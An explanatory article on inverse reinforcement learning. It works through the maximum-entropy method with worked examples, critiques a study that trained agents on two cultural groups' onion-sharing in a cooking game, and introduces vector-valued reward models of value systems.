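# Learning a Culture's Moral Code as a Multi-Dimensional Reward Function

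## The claim, and how inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour. From a record of what people did, a program infers a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action and under which that behaviour would have been worth choosing. Engineers have used IRL to teach a model helicopter manoeuvres from an expert's flights and to predict taxi drivers' routes. A more ambitious idea is that IRL could learn a culture's moral code from its members' behaviour, much as a child learns one at home. Here "moral code" is a descriptive term for the standards of conduct that a group puts forward and accepts as moral, whether or not an outsider would endorse them.

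Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the idea in *Culturally-attuned AI*, after training programs on the helping behaviour of two groups of US residents in a cooking game. They concluded that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "could in principle" learn "complex multi-dimensional reward functions" for moral and ethical codes, given training beyond that narrow game. This possibility goes well beyond what the experiment showed.

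An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), made a stronger claim in its abstract, that an AI agent working in a community should acquire that community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published abstract replaces that phrase with "values, norms, and behaviors". Both versions make the comparison with a child. Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist and co-author, told the University of Washington (2025) that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", because parents model the behavior they want and children absorb it. The project's funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes a much larger plan, in which people from many cultures would "raise" AI systems in online virtual worlds.

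The comparison fits IRL only in part. Joseph (2025) reports in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Meltzoff also said a person's moral code begins to form through interactions with family and community. A standard IRL program learns from existing recordings, so it doesn't interact with people who respond to it, as a child does.

### A taxi driver's choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error which conduct earns the most reward. IRL starts with known conduct and infers the reward function. Both use the same vocabulary, and the example of a taxi driver crossing Pittsburgh illustrates each term. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed their version of IRL on this case in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

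The *state* is the stretch of road the cab is on, and the *actions* are the turns open to the driver at the next junction. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with a given probability. For example, the driver might always turn left before the bridge, or turn left there two times in three. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, here the GPS trace of one trip. *Features* are measurable properties of a situation that the reward may depend on, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road or the number of hard left turns. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features.

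The reward function turns features into a number. In the simplest form it is a weighted sum,

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, each $\phi$ a feature and each $\theta$ the weight on that feature. For a driver the rewards are mostly negative, since roads cost time, fuel and nerves. However many features go in, a single number comes out, and that makes the reward a *scalar* reward.

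What an agent is modelled as maximising is the total over the whole trip, which the field calls the *return*. Often later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver receives rewards of −60, −30 and −90 on three successive stretches of road. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is −180. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is −(60 + 27 + 72.9), or about −160, because later rewards are discounted more and the largest penalty comes last. Some recent work, such as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), uses the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

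### From trips back to weights

To infer rewards from trips, a program needs an assumption about how conduct depends on reward. "Drivers always take the best route" is too strict, because real drivers miss turns and no interesting set of weights would make every trip the best one. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that people choose a path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

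$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is the list of its feature totals, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the same exponentials over all available paths. Dividing by $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

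The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each type of road. Under this principle, we choose the most spread-out of them, which makes some paths more likely than others only as far as those averages require.

The learning itself is a loop. The program guesses some weights and works out how a driver with those weights would behave. It compares the prediction with the recorded trips, shifts the weights so as to shrink the difference, and starts again. What it is climbing towards is the set of weights that makes the recorded trips most probable. For $m$ recorded trips, the average log-likelihood is

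$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\zeta_i \mid \theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the list of average feature totals in the recordings. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta .$$

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the drivers cover more miles of interstate than the current weights predict, the weight on interstate miles goes up. When the counts match, the gradient is zero and the loop stops.

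The same comparison works with *visitation counts*, the number of times a trajectory passes through each state. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and adjusts the network using the difference between observed and expected visits. Oliveira and colleagues used this method.

Chance complicates matters. Suppose a short cut runs over a level crossing that is sometimes closed. A formula that scores whole trips by how they turned out can make a lucky run over the crossing look very likely, as though the driver could choose the luck, and the modelled driver becomes a gambler. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) locates the fault in letting an action depend on states that come after it. Ziebart's later *causal* version removes the fault by conditioning each action only on what has already happened. Gleave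 and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. Its policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action plus the expected discounted value of what follows, and $V(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. For two actions in the same state, $V$ cancels, so the log odds of one action against the other are the difference between their $Q$ values.

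The built-in randomness also lets the model treat poor choices as random mistakes, which Gleave and Toyer count as an advantage for modelling people. This suits a missed turn better than a moral lapse, because people who believe in giving but regularly fail to give are not erring at random. The model is likely to assign giving a lower reward because of their failures.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on real drivers. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403. Given only the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always predicted the fastest route scored 72.4%, and rival IRL methods scored between 75% and 78%. These results are good evidence that the learned weights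 predict driving, but weaker evidence about what the drivers care about. Matching the feature counts guarantees that the program does as well as the drivers by their own standard, provided that standard is a weighted sum of the same features. But this guarantee holds whatever the drivers' true weights are, so it doesn't show that the learned weights match them.

### Two communities that share food

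A smaller, invented case shows what kind of number comes out. In communities A and B, someone who has food meets someone who has none, and either shares the food or keeps it. Members of A share in 30% of such encounters and members of B in 10%. Nothing follows from the choice, so $Q$ is just the immediate reward, and the reward of sharing relative to keeping is the logarithm of the odds:

- for A, ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85
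- for B, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20

The loop reaches the same answer more slowly. If the only feature is 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping, and A's weight starts at zero, the model predicts sharing in 50% of encounters. The observed rate is 30%, so the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and adding the full gradient moves the weight to −0.2. The model now predicts 45%, so the gradient shrinks to −0.15 and the next step moves the weight to −0.35. Further steps bring the weight closer to −0.85, where the predicted rate is 30% and the gradient is zero.

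Both numbers are negative because people in both communities keep their food more often than they share it. That does not mean that either community thinks sharing is wrong. Perhaps everyone in A admires sharing but finds it hard to do when hungry. The difference between the two numbers, 1.35, means that the odds of sharing are about 3.9 times as high in A as in B. The values −2.20 and −0.85 do not show that people in B dislike sharing 2.6 times as much, because the unit of reward depends on how consistently people choose, and the two communities may differ in that too.

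The difference in rates also doesn't establish whether A is more generous than B. If A had a good harvest and B a famine, the same attitude to sharing could produce both rates. An analyst could account for this by adding a feature for how much food the giver has left, but someone has to think of that feature and measure it. A rate of 30% is also consistent with both a community where everyone shares sometimes and one where three in ten people always share and the rest never do.

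### Copying people, and asking them

One could also skip the reward function and train a program to copy people by predicting what they do in each state. For A, it would learn to share three times in ten. In this one-step case, the copy contains the same information as the reward, since 30% and −0.85 can each be calculated from the other. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that supervised copying would also have given them an agent with each group's average behaviour.

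The main reason to infer a reward function is that it can predict behavior in new situations. Suppose members of A share one portion of food in 30% of encounters and two portions in 15%. The log-odds drop from −0.85 to −1.73, so the second portion lowers the reward for sharing by 0.89. If the reward falls in proportion to the amount shared, the log-odds of sharing half a portion are about −0.40, which corresponds to a rate of 40%. A table copied from the responses to one and two portions would have no entry for half a portion. This calculation is just logistic regression, a standard statistical method. IRL adds something when actions have consequences several steps later and the program must plan with the reward it has inferred.

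Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue in general terms that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy unusable, while a reward function carries over and may only need extending to new states. They illustrate IRL with a car merging into motorway traffic, where recorded merges could reveal drivers' preferences about safety and speed. The argument is sound if the features that mattered in the recordings also matter in the new place, and in the same way. The 40% prediction depends entirely on the assumption that cost is proportional to the amount.

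A third approach is to ask people for their judgments. In *preference-based learning*, a person says which of two outcomes or courses of action is better, and a program fits a reward function to many such answers. The usual formula has the same exponential form, but it is applied to people's answers instead of their conduct. If 80% of the people in A say that sharing is better than keeping, the inferred reward of sharing is ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, whereas the reward inferred from their conduct was −0.85. Gleave and Toyer note that questions can also remove ambiguities that demonstrations leave, because they can cover situations that nobody has demonstrated. However, this method requires more mental effort from the person answering.

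Oliveira and colleagues chose to have an AI learn from people's conduct because they wanted to imitate a child's implicit learning. They contrast their approach with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected explicit judgments about the ethics of self-driving cars, and with Delphi, which drew on people's judgments of described scenarios. Learning from conduct avoids having to question people, but it also leaves out the most direct evidence of what they think is right.

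### What the claim would require

Moving from taxi routes to a moral code raises two questions. The first is whether a single number can represent a code that covers fairness, safety, duties and prohibitions. The neural network that Oliveira and colleagues trained takes in 18 numbers describing the state of the game and returns only one. The second is whether recordings of behaviour can identify the reward function that people act on. Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour, so even unlimited recordings might not be enough.

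A reward function inferred from conduct reflects whatever motivates people, including appetite, habit and fear of being caught, so it might not be moral even if the program recovered it. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research published before January 2024 and listed seven papers that used IRL or a variant to obtain ethical behaviour. In one, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. The reviewers thought such examples were closer to learning preferences than to learning anything with ethical force.

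The learned reward function also depends on whose conduct is used. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to 25 taxi drivers, which is harmless if the aim is to predict a route. But a culture includes dissenters and people whose conduct other members condemn.

Checking the learned reward function is harder still. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much worse off an agent would be if it acted on that function, but they note that this requires the true reward function. In a simulation, the researcher has written the true function. Nobody has written one for a culture, so any test must draw on other evidence, such as what the culture's members say is right and how they act in situations outside the recordings.

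## Altruism learned from two groups in a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist on average, meaning that they give more weight to the welfare of the group, and White Americans as more individualist. The researchers therefore expected the Latino participants to help more. They found participants through three websites where people do short tasks for money. One of these, Prolific, supplied 203 participants, who earned $2 each for about ten minutes.

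### The kitchen

The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game. Two chefs each work in one half of a divided kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and takes it to a delivery point. Each soup earns that chef 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The screen always shows both scores and the remaining time.

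The chef on the right has to walk further to fetch onions. The chef on the left can spare the other this walk by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time the left chef could spend making soup. The partner in every round was a computer program, though the participants didn't know this. When the program controlled the right chef, an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge as a call for help each time that chef passed it empty-handed.

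Participants took the easier left side in Rounds 1 and 3 and the harder right side in Round 2. In Round 2, the researchers randomly gave half of them a partner that left onions on the bridge and the other half a partner that never did. This tested whether receiving help makes people more helpful afterwards.

Pay did not depend on the number of soups, so participants who gave away an onion lost points but no money. The researchers acknowledge that this may have increased the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if soups earned money.

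### How far apart the groups were

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (F = 11.81, P < 0.001). However, statistical significance doesn't tell us how different the groups were. A common measure of that is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

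$$d = \frac{0.24 - 0.14}{\sqrt{\dfrac{109 \times 0.28^2 + 189 \times 0.21^2}{298}}} = \frac{0.10}{0.238} \approx 0.4$$

If sharing followed a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a *d* of 0.4 would mean the two curves overlapped by about 84%. If one person were picked at random from each group, the Latino participant would share more than the White participant about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

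These figures are only a rough guide, because sharing can't have followed a bell curve. A bell curve with the White group's mean and standard deviation would put a quarter of its members below zero onions shared, which is impossible. Probably many people shared little or nothing and a few shared a lot. The F value implies that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, so it is a weak predictor of how any one person will play.

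### Sex, politics and a favour received

Women made up 77.9% of the White participants but 51.8% of the Latino participants. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men were about 10% more altruistic than women in Round 1, after they controlled for age, gender and politics, and that this effect was double the overall difference between the two cultural groups. They also report that Latino participants remained significantly more collaborative than White participants.

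The larger share of men in the Latino sample therefore doesn't fully explain the cultural difference, but it probably enlarged it. If the effect of cultural group is *g* with sex held constant, and the effect of being male is 2*g*, then the 26.1-percentage-point difference in the share of men would make the raw gap *g* + 0.261 × 2*g*, or about 1.52*g*. About a third of the raw gap would then come from the larger share of men. This estimate assumes that the two effects add together and that the supplement compares them on the same scale.

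The AI agents learned from the raw records of each group, with no adjustment for sex. The White sample was 78% female, unlike the White American population, so its agent learned partly from who happened to be recruited. If the researchers had instead sorted the same 300 people by sex, the resulting "male" and "female" agents would probably have differed more than the "Latino" and "White" agents did. Inverse reinforcement learning would fit either pair equally well, and it doesn't show which differences are cultural.

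Receiving help had a larger effect than group membership. Participants whose partner gave them onions in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as they had in Round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001). Those whose partner gave them nothing hardly changed (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). Both sets of participants had spent a minute on the harder side of the kitchen, so the longer walk can't explain the increase. The researchers assigned the helpful partner at random, which they couldn't do with cultural group, so this result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between cultural groups.

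Latino participants still tended to share more than White participants in Round 3, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, possibly because the data were noisier. Politics may also have affected sharing. Among participants who had received help, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than those in the centre, but there was no such difference among participants who had not. The researchers calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to rule out false negatives. They had 141 on the left, 101 in the centre and 58 on the right.

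If a minute of kindness from a stranger can double someone's sharing, it's hard to treat the Round 1 rate as a measure of a fixed value. It's plausible that participants had a stable but conditional value, such as "help people who help you" or "do as others do here". Round 1 would then show how people behave before they know what their partner is like. Oliveira and colleagues compare the change in sharing to the way people adjust their behaviour to that of others. But an agent could learn a conditional rule only from data that include the condition, and the researchers trained their agents on Round 1 alone.

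Everyone in Round 1 also faced the same type of partner in the same kitchen. A participant might pass an onion because they care about the other player, are curious about the bridge, or believe the game rewards cooperation. Varying the partners might help separate these motives. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model agents as weighing their own welfare against that of others. They find that placing agents in different groups makes it possible to reliably identify both what the agents want for themselves and how altruistic they are.

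### From onions to a reward function

To train the agents, the researchers cut the Round 1 recordings into short traces. Each trace began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they dropped it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers trained one agent on the Latino participants' traces and one on the White participants' traces. For reference, they trained two more, one on altruistic behaviour only and one on non-altruistic behaviour only.

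These totals are hard to reconcile with the reported group averages of 0.14 and 0.24 onions per soup. Participants put the other 2,482 onions into their own pots, enough for at most 827 soups, so the 476 onions on the bridge come to at least 0.58 per soup. An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of totals, but this gap is large and the paper does not explain it. The published rates may be per onion cooked instead of per soup, since 476 divided by 2,482 is 0.19. This mix-up would not change the standardised difference of 0.4, but it would change how generous both groups appear.

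The reward function took in 18 numbers at each step:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the agent has an onion | 1 |
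| Whether the other agent has an onion | 1 |

A small neural network with 200 hidden units turned these into a single reward. The researchers trained it with the loop described earlier, using visitation counts. They evaluated the result by how closely the agent's movements matched the participants'. They describe no test on participants left out of the training, whereas Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on taxi trips that were not in its training data.

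The reward function's inputs limit what it could express. They leave out the partner's call for help, the two scores, the time left, events in earlier rounds and how far the partner must walk. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may implicitly capture fairness, because the player on the easier side gives something up to help someone in an unfair position. But the unfairness was the same in every trace, so the traces would look the same whether a person helps only the disadvantaged or helps everyone.

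### The sharing ratio

To compare the agents, the researchers calculated a *sharing ratio* from each learned reward function. They took human traces that ended in sharing and human traces that ended in cooking, and worked out the average reward per step that the function assigned to each kind:

$$\text{ART}(\tau, rf) = \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{n_\tau} \text{norm}\big(rf(t)\big), \qquad \text{SR} = \frac{\text{ART}_{\text{sharing}}}{\text{ART}_{\text{cooking}}}$$

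Here $\tau$ is a trajectory with $n_\tau$ steps, $rf$ is the learned reward function, and "norm" rescales the rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a sharing trajectory has rescaled rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a cooking trajectory has 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, so the sharing ratio is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

As expected, the agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking. The cooking-only agent's ratio was still above zero because walking to the bridge and walking to the stove share features, such as carrying an onion, that earn some reward on either walk.

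The University of Washington described this result as the Latino-trained agent giving away more onions, but the ratio compares average rewards per step, whereas an agent chooses its actions to maximise total reward. In the example above, the totals are 1.5 and 3.5, much further apart than the averages. An agent with a higher sharing ratio will usually share more, but the ratio doesn't measure how often it shares. The researchers also trained only one reward function for each group. Retraining on many random subsets of the participants would show how much of the difference between the two ratios is due to chance.

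Oliveira and colleagues then looked at three of the inputs. Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the pot, which reflects the aim of the game. The Latino-trained function put a higher value on an onion being on the bridge and on the other agent having an onion than the White-trained one did. They say an advantage of their method is that people could inspect such values to see what an AI system has learned.

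An onion on the bridge is a natural sign of helping. The other agent having an onion is more ambiguous, because each trace ends when the participant puts an onion down, before the partner can pick it up. Any onion the partner holds during a trace came from an earlier gift or from the partner's own store. The value attached to this input may therefore partly reflect what the partner happened to be doing while the participant carried an onion. This matters because the researchers used the same value in their most ambitious test.

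### New kitchens

To test whether the two reward functions captured more than a memorised route, the researchers tried them in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

This is reasonable evidence that the learned rewards don't depend on one particular floor plan. But the same two reward functions produced all six results, so they don't count as six independent confirmations of a cultural difference. If the Latino-trained function rewards sharing more because of a quirk in the sample, that quirk will affect the results in every kitchen. The researchers also didn't report how people from either group play in the new layouts, so the results could only be compared with the order of the groups in the original layout.

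### From onions to money

The researchers also tested the learned values in a different game, called "Keep or Donate". An AI agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At each step, both pay expenses of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent receives only 2. At each of 100 steps, the AI agent chooses whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit.

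The researchers matched the inputs of the two games by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The second match is odd, because an onion in the pot is already partway to earning points, and the inputs included a closer equivalent, "agent has onion". All four agents received a weight of 1 for having the resource themselves. The weights for the other agent having it were 0 for the non-altruistic agent, 0.08 for the White-trained agent, 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 1 for the fully altruistic agent. The researchers also added a hand-chosen penalty of −1 for the AI agent running out of money.

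Let $X$ be the AI agent's balance, $Y$ the other agent's balance and $w$ the weight on the other agent. If the penalty applies at every step that the AI agent spends at zero, the reward is

$$r(X,Y) = \mathbf{1}[X>0] + w\,\mathbf{1}[Y>0] - \mathbf{1}[X=0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The function checks only whether each balance is above zero. It ignores how much money either agent has. The effect is easiest to see by dividing 41 units between the two agents in different ways:

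| AI agent's balance | Other agent's balance | Reward, White-trained | Reward, Latino-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 20 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 41 | −0.92 | −0.73 |

An almost equal split earns no more than a split of 40 to 1. The researchers therefore carried over only a concern that the other agent should not be penniless. It doesn't take into account equality, how poor the other agent is above zero, or whether that agent deserves or has asked for help. Giving to someone who already has money is useful only as insurance against later expenses.

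The weights also measure this concern. For the AI agent, a step with money is worth 2 more than a step without it. For the White-trained agent, keeping the other agent above zero for 25 steps is worth as much as keeping itself above zero for one. The equivalent is about 7 steps for the Latino-trained agent, and 2 even for the "fully altruistic" agent.

The AI agent earns about 1.25 units per step on average and spends 1.2, while the other agent earns about 0.25 and also spends 1.2, so the AI agent can't keep both of them above zero for long. When it has plenty of money and a salary is due soon, a gift barely raises its risk of running out, so any weight above zero makes donating worthwhile. When its balance is low, a gift raises that risk more. If a donated unit keeps the other agent above zero for one extra step, the White-trained agent should donate only if this adds less than 0.04 steps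 to its own expected time at zero, and the Latino-trained agent only if it adds less than 0.135. Consistent with this, Oliveira and colleagues observed that the agents tended to donate more when their own balance was high and the other agent had run out.

Over 100 simulated episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent. At first glance, this looks like a successful prediction about a new situation. But the order of the two agents follows almost entirely from the weights. Let $A$ be the reward that a policy is expected to earn from the AI agent's own balance, and $B$ the expected number of steps that the other agent spends above zero, discounted if later steps count for less. The agent then maximises $A + wB$. Suppose that policy 1 is best for a smaller weight $w_1$ and policy 2 is best for a larger weight $w_2$. Then

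$$A_1 + w_1B_1 \ge A_2 + w_1B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 + w_2B_2 \ge A_1 + w_2B_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives

$$(w_2 - w_1)(B_2 - B_1) \ge 0 .$$

Since $w_2$ is larger than $w_1$, $B_2$ can't be smaller than $B_1$. An optimal agent with a weight of 0.27 will therefore protect the other agent at least as much as one with a weight of 0.08. Donations could follow a slightly different pattern from time above zero, and the learning algorithm only approximates the best policy. Still, it would have been surprising if the agent with the lower weight had donated more.

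The researchers repeated the simulation with 200-step episodes and with different probabilities for the expenses, and the order stayed the same. The inequality also holds in all these versions, so the repetitions add little evidence that the agents learned anything about a culture.

A different definition of altruism would have led to different conduct. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained agents to help by increasing the number of situations that another agent can reach. In one of their simulations, the helper stands on a switch to hold a door open so that the other agent can reach an apple. On this definition, a gift to someone who already has money can still be altruistic if it opens up new options. Franzmeyer and colleagues also judged the helper by how well the other agent did, whereas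 Oliveira and colleagues counted donations. We can't tell from the cooking game recordings which definition is closer to what either group of participants cared about.

No people played "Keep or Donate". Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the game as the AI agents did, and say a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". They also say one narrow task may not be enough, citing a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving tradition.

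### The researchers' own claims and caveats

The paper's language became more cautious between the preprint and publication. The preprint's title, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, included the phrase "Implicit Learning of Human Value Systems", while the published title refers to "altruistic cultural values". The preprint's abstract described a universal moral code for AI as "difficult or even impossible" to construct, and the published abstract describes the task as "challenging". "Codes" became "values, norms, and behaviors", and "should acquire" became "could similarly learn". The new title better describes an experiment on passing onions, although the paper's conclusion still extends the method to moral and ethical codes.

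Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limitations. They studied two groups and one behaviour, and designed the inputs by hand for one game. The game offered a single clear way to be altruistic, whereas real decisions may have no right answer. They also didn't ask participants what they believed or intended. If some participants guessed that their partner was a computer, for example, passing it an onion may have had nothing to do with altruism.

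They also acknowledge that an AI that learns from a community could pick up its prejudices. They suggest that designers could add filters to monitor what the system learns and does, and block conduct that is discriminatory or breaks the law or the society's principles. This is a sensible precaution, but the filters would need a standard for deciding what to block. Some of the most important moral rules would then come from the designers or the law rather than from people's behaviour.

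Rajesh Rao, the paper's senior author, was more optimistic when he spoke to the University of Washington. He said the team thinks the demonstrations "would scale" with more, and more varied, data from each culture, and that a company could use the approach to fine-tune a model before deploying it in that culture. The experiment offers little basis for predicting this, because the researchers did not vary the amount of data or the number of values. More recordings of the same game would make the estimates more precise, but they would not reveal a concern for fairness or a duty to return favours unless the game and the list of inputs also changed.

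## Moral dimensions as a vector of values with weights

A reward function can be "multi-dimensional" in two ways. A scalar reward, like the one learned from the cooking game, may depend on many features but still returns a single number. A *vector reward* returns a list of numbers, one for each value, such as fairness or safety.

In the invented community A, members share food in 30% of encounters, which gives sharing a reward of −0.85 relative to keeping. Suppose this reward is the sum of two components, +1.00 because the gift helps a hungry person and −1.85 because the giver loses food. A vector keeps these components separate, so we can see which value sharing serves and which it works against. We can also change the weights. If food mattered half as much to the giver after a good harvest, the total would be 1.00 − 0.925, or about 0.08, and the predicted rate of sharing would rise to 52%.

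But the recordings don't determine the two components. Components of +2.00 and −2.85 also add up to −0.85 and predict the same 30%, yet they predict 64% after the harvest. As long as the weights stay fixed, a vector reward and its weighted sum make the same predictions, so an analyst who wants the components needs other evidence of how far each act promotes each value.

### Labels, groundings and weights

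Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal model that keeps these pieces apart. It starts with a list of labels, $V = \{v_1, \dots, v_m\}$. A label such as "fairness" has no content until someone specifies what it means in a particular setting. An *alignment function* $A_i(e)$ does this by giving a number for how far an option $e$ promotes or demotes value $v_i$. Together, the alignment functions form the *grounding function*:

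$$G(e) = \big(A_1(e), \dots, A_m(e)\big)$$

A person's *value system* is the order in which they rank the options, given this grounding. The model represents that order by a weighted sum,

$$U_j(e) = w_1A_1(e) + \dots + w_mA_m(e),$$

where the weights $w$ belong to person $j$ and none is negative. A person may be indifferent to a value but never prefers to see it damaged. Two different formulas represent the same value system if they rank every pair of options in the same order.

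For conduct that unfolds over time, the researchers use a *multi-objective Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward vector with one component per value. The alignment of a whole trajectory with a value is the sum of that component over its steps. Since both operations are sums, the weights can go in at each step:

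$$R_j(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_mR_m(s,a)$$

The result is an ordinary scalar reward for person $j$, and standard methods can plan with it.

Adding up values step by step is a strong assumption, because it can make an arrangement that is fair over time count as unfair. Suppose two people take turns eating a whole loaf on alternate days. They eat the same amount over two days, but each day's division is as unequal as possible, so the summed daily penalties for inequality are high. The model can avoid this only if the state records who ate yesterday. The researchers also assume that people choose mainly by their values and consider other motives only to break ties, which they acknowledge restricts the model. This assumption is plainly false for hungry people deciding whether to share, unless the analyst includes hunger as one of the components.

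The program learns the grounding before it learns the weights. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and indicate how much better one of them promotes that value, in the form

$$y = \frac{e^{A_i(\tau)}}{e^{A_i(\tau)} + e^{A_i(\tau')}} .$$

A $y$ of 0.5 means that $\tau$ and the alternative promote the value equally, and a $y$ near 1 means that $\tau$ promotes it much more. Behaviour alone would be a poor guide to these comparisons, because if someone always chooses action $a$ over $b$ and $c$, we learn that $a$ is best but not how $b$ compares with $c$. Once the program has a grounding, it applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a person's behaviour, adjusting only the weights.

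The researchers tested the method in simulation. In one test, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating occupants or preparing equipment. The two values are "professionalism" (following good firefighting practice) and "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). Evacuating people from a fierce fire in an unfamiliar building scores high on proximity and may score low on professionalism. After training on 10,000 graded comparisons, the learned grounding agreed with the true one on more than 98% of new comparisons. The program then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

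These results show that the algorithm works when the model is true, since the researchers programmed the simulated firefighters to follow weighted sums. The program also received the exact frequencies of the firefighters' actions, calculated from their policies, whereas a study of real people would have only a limited set of recordings. Even in simulation, some of the learned weights were wrong in a road network where two of the values tended to rise and fall together.

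### Changing the units reverses the choice

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain their model with a driver who chooses between two routes. The short route through the city centre is quicker but burns more fuel in traffic. The motorway takes slightly longer and uses less. The driver values efficiency, with a weight of 2, and sustainability, with a weight of 1. Each route gets a negative score for the time it takes and another for the fuel it uses. The weighted total is 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 for the city route and 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway, even though efficiency has the larger weight and favours the city route, because the fuel saved outweighs the extra time.

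Suppose we count time in half-hours instead of hours. The number for each route's time doubles, but the routes haven't changed.

| Route and unit of time | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, original unit | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway, original unit | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| City centre, half-size unit | −3.6 | −2.0 | −9.2 |
| Motorway, half-size unit | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.6 |

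With the same weights, the city route now wins. To get the original choice back, we have to halve the weight on efficiency from 2 to 1. In general, multiplying a component by $c$ and dividing its weight by $c$ leaves every choice as it was:

$$w_iA_i = \frac{w_i}{c}\,(c\,A_i)$$

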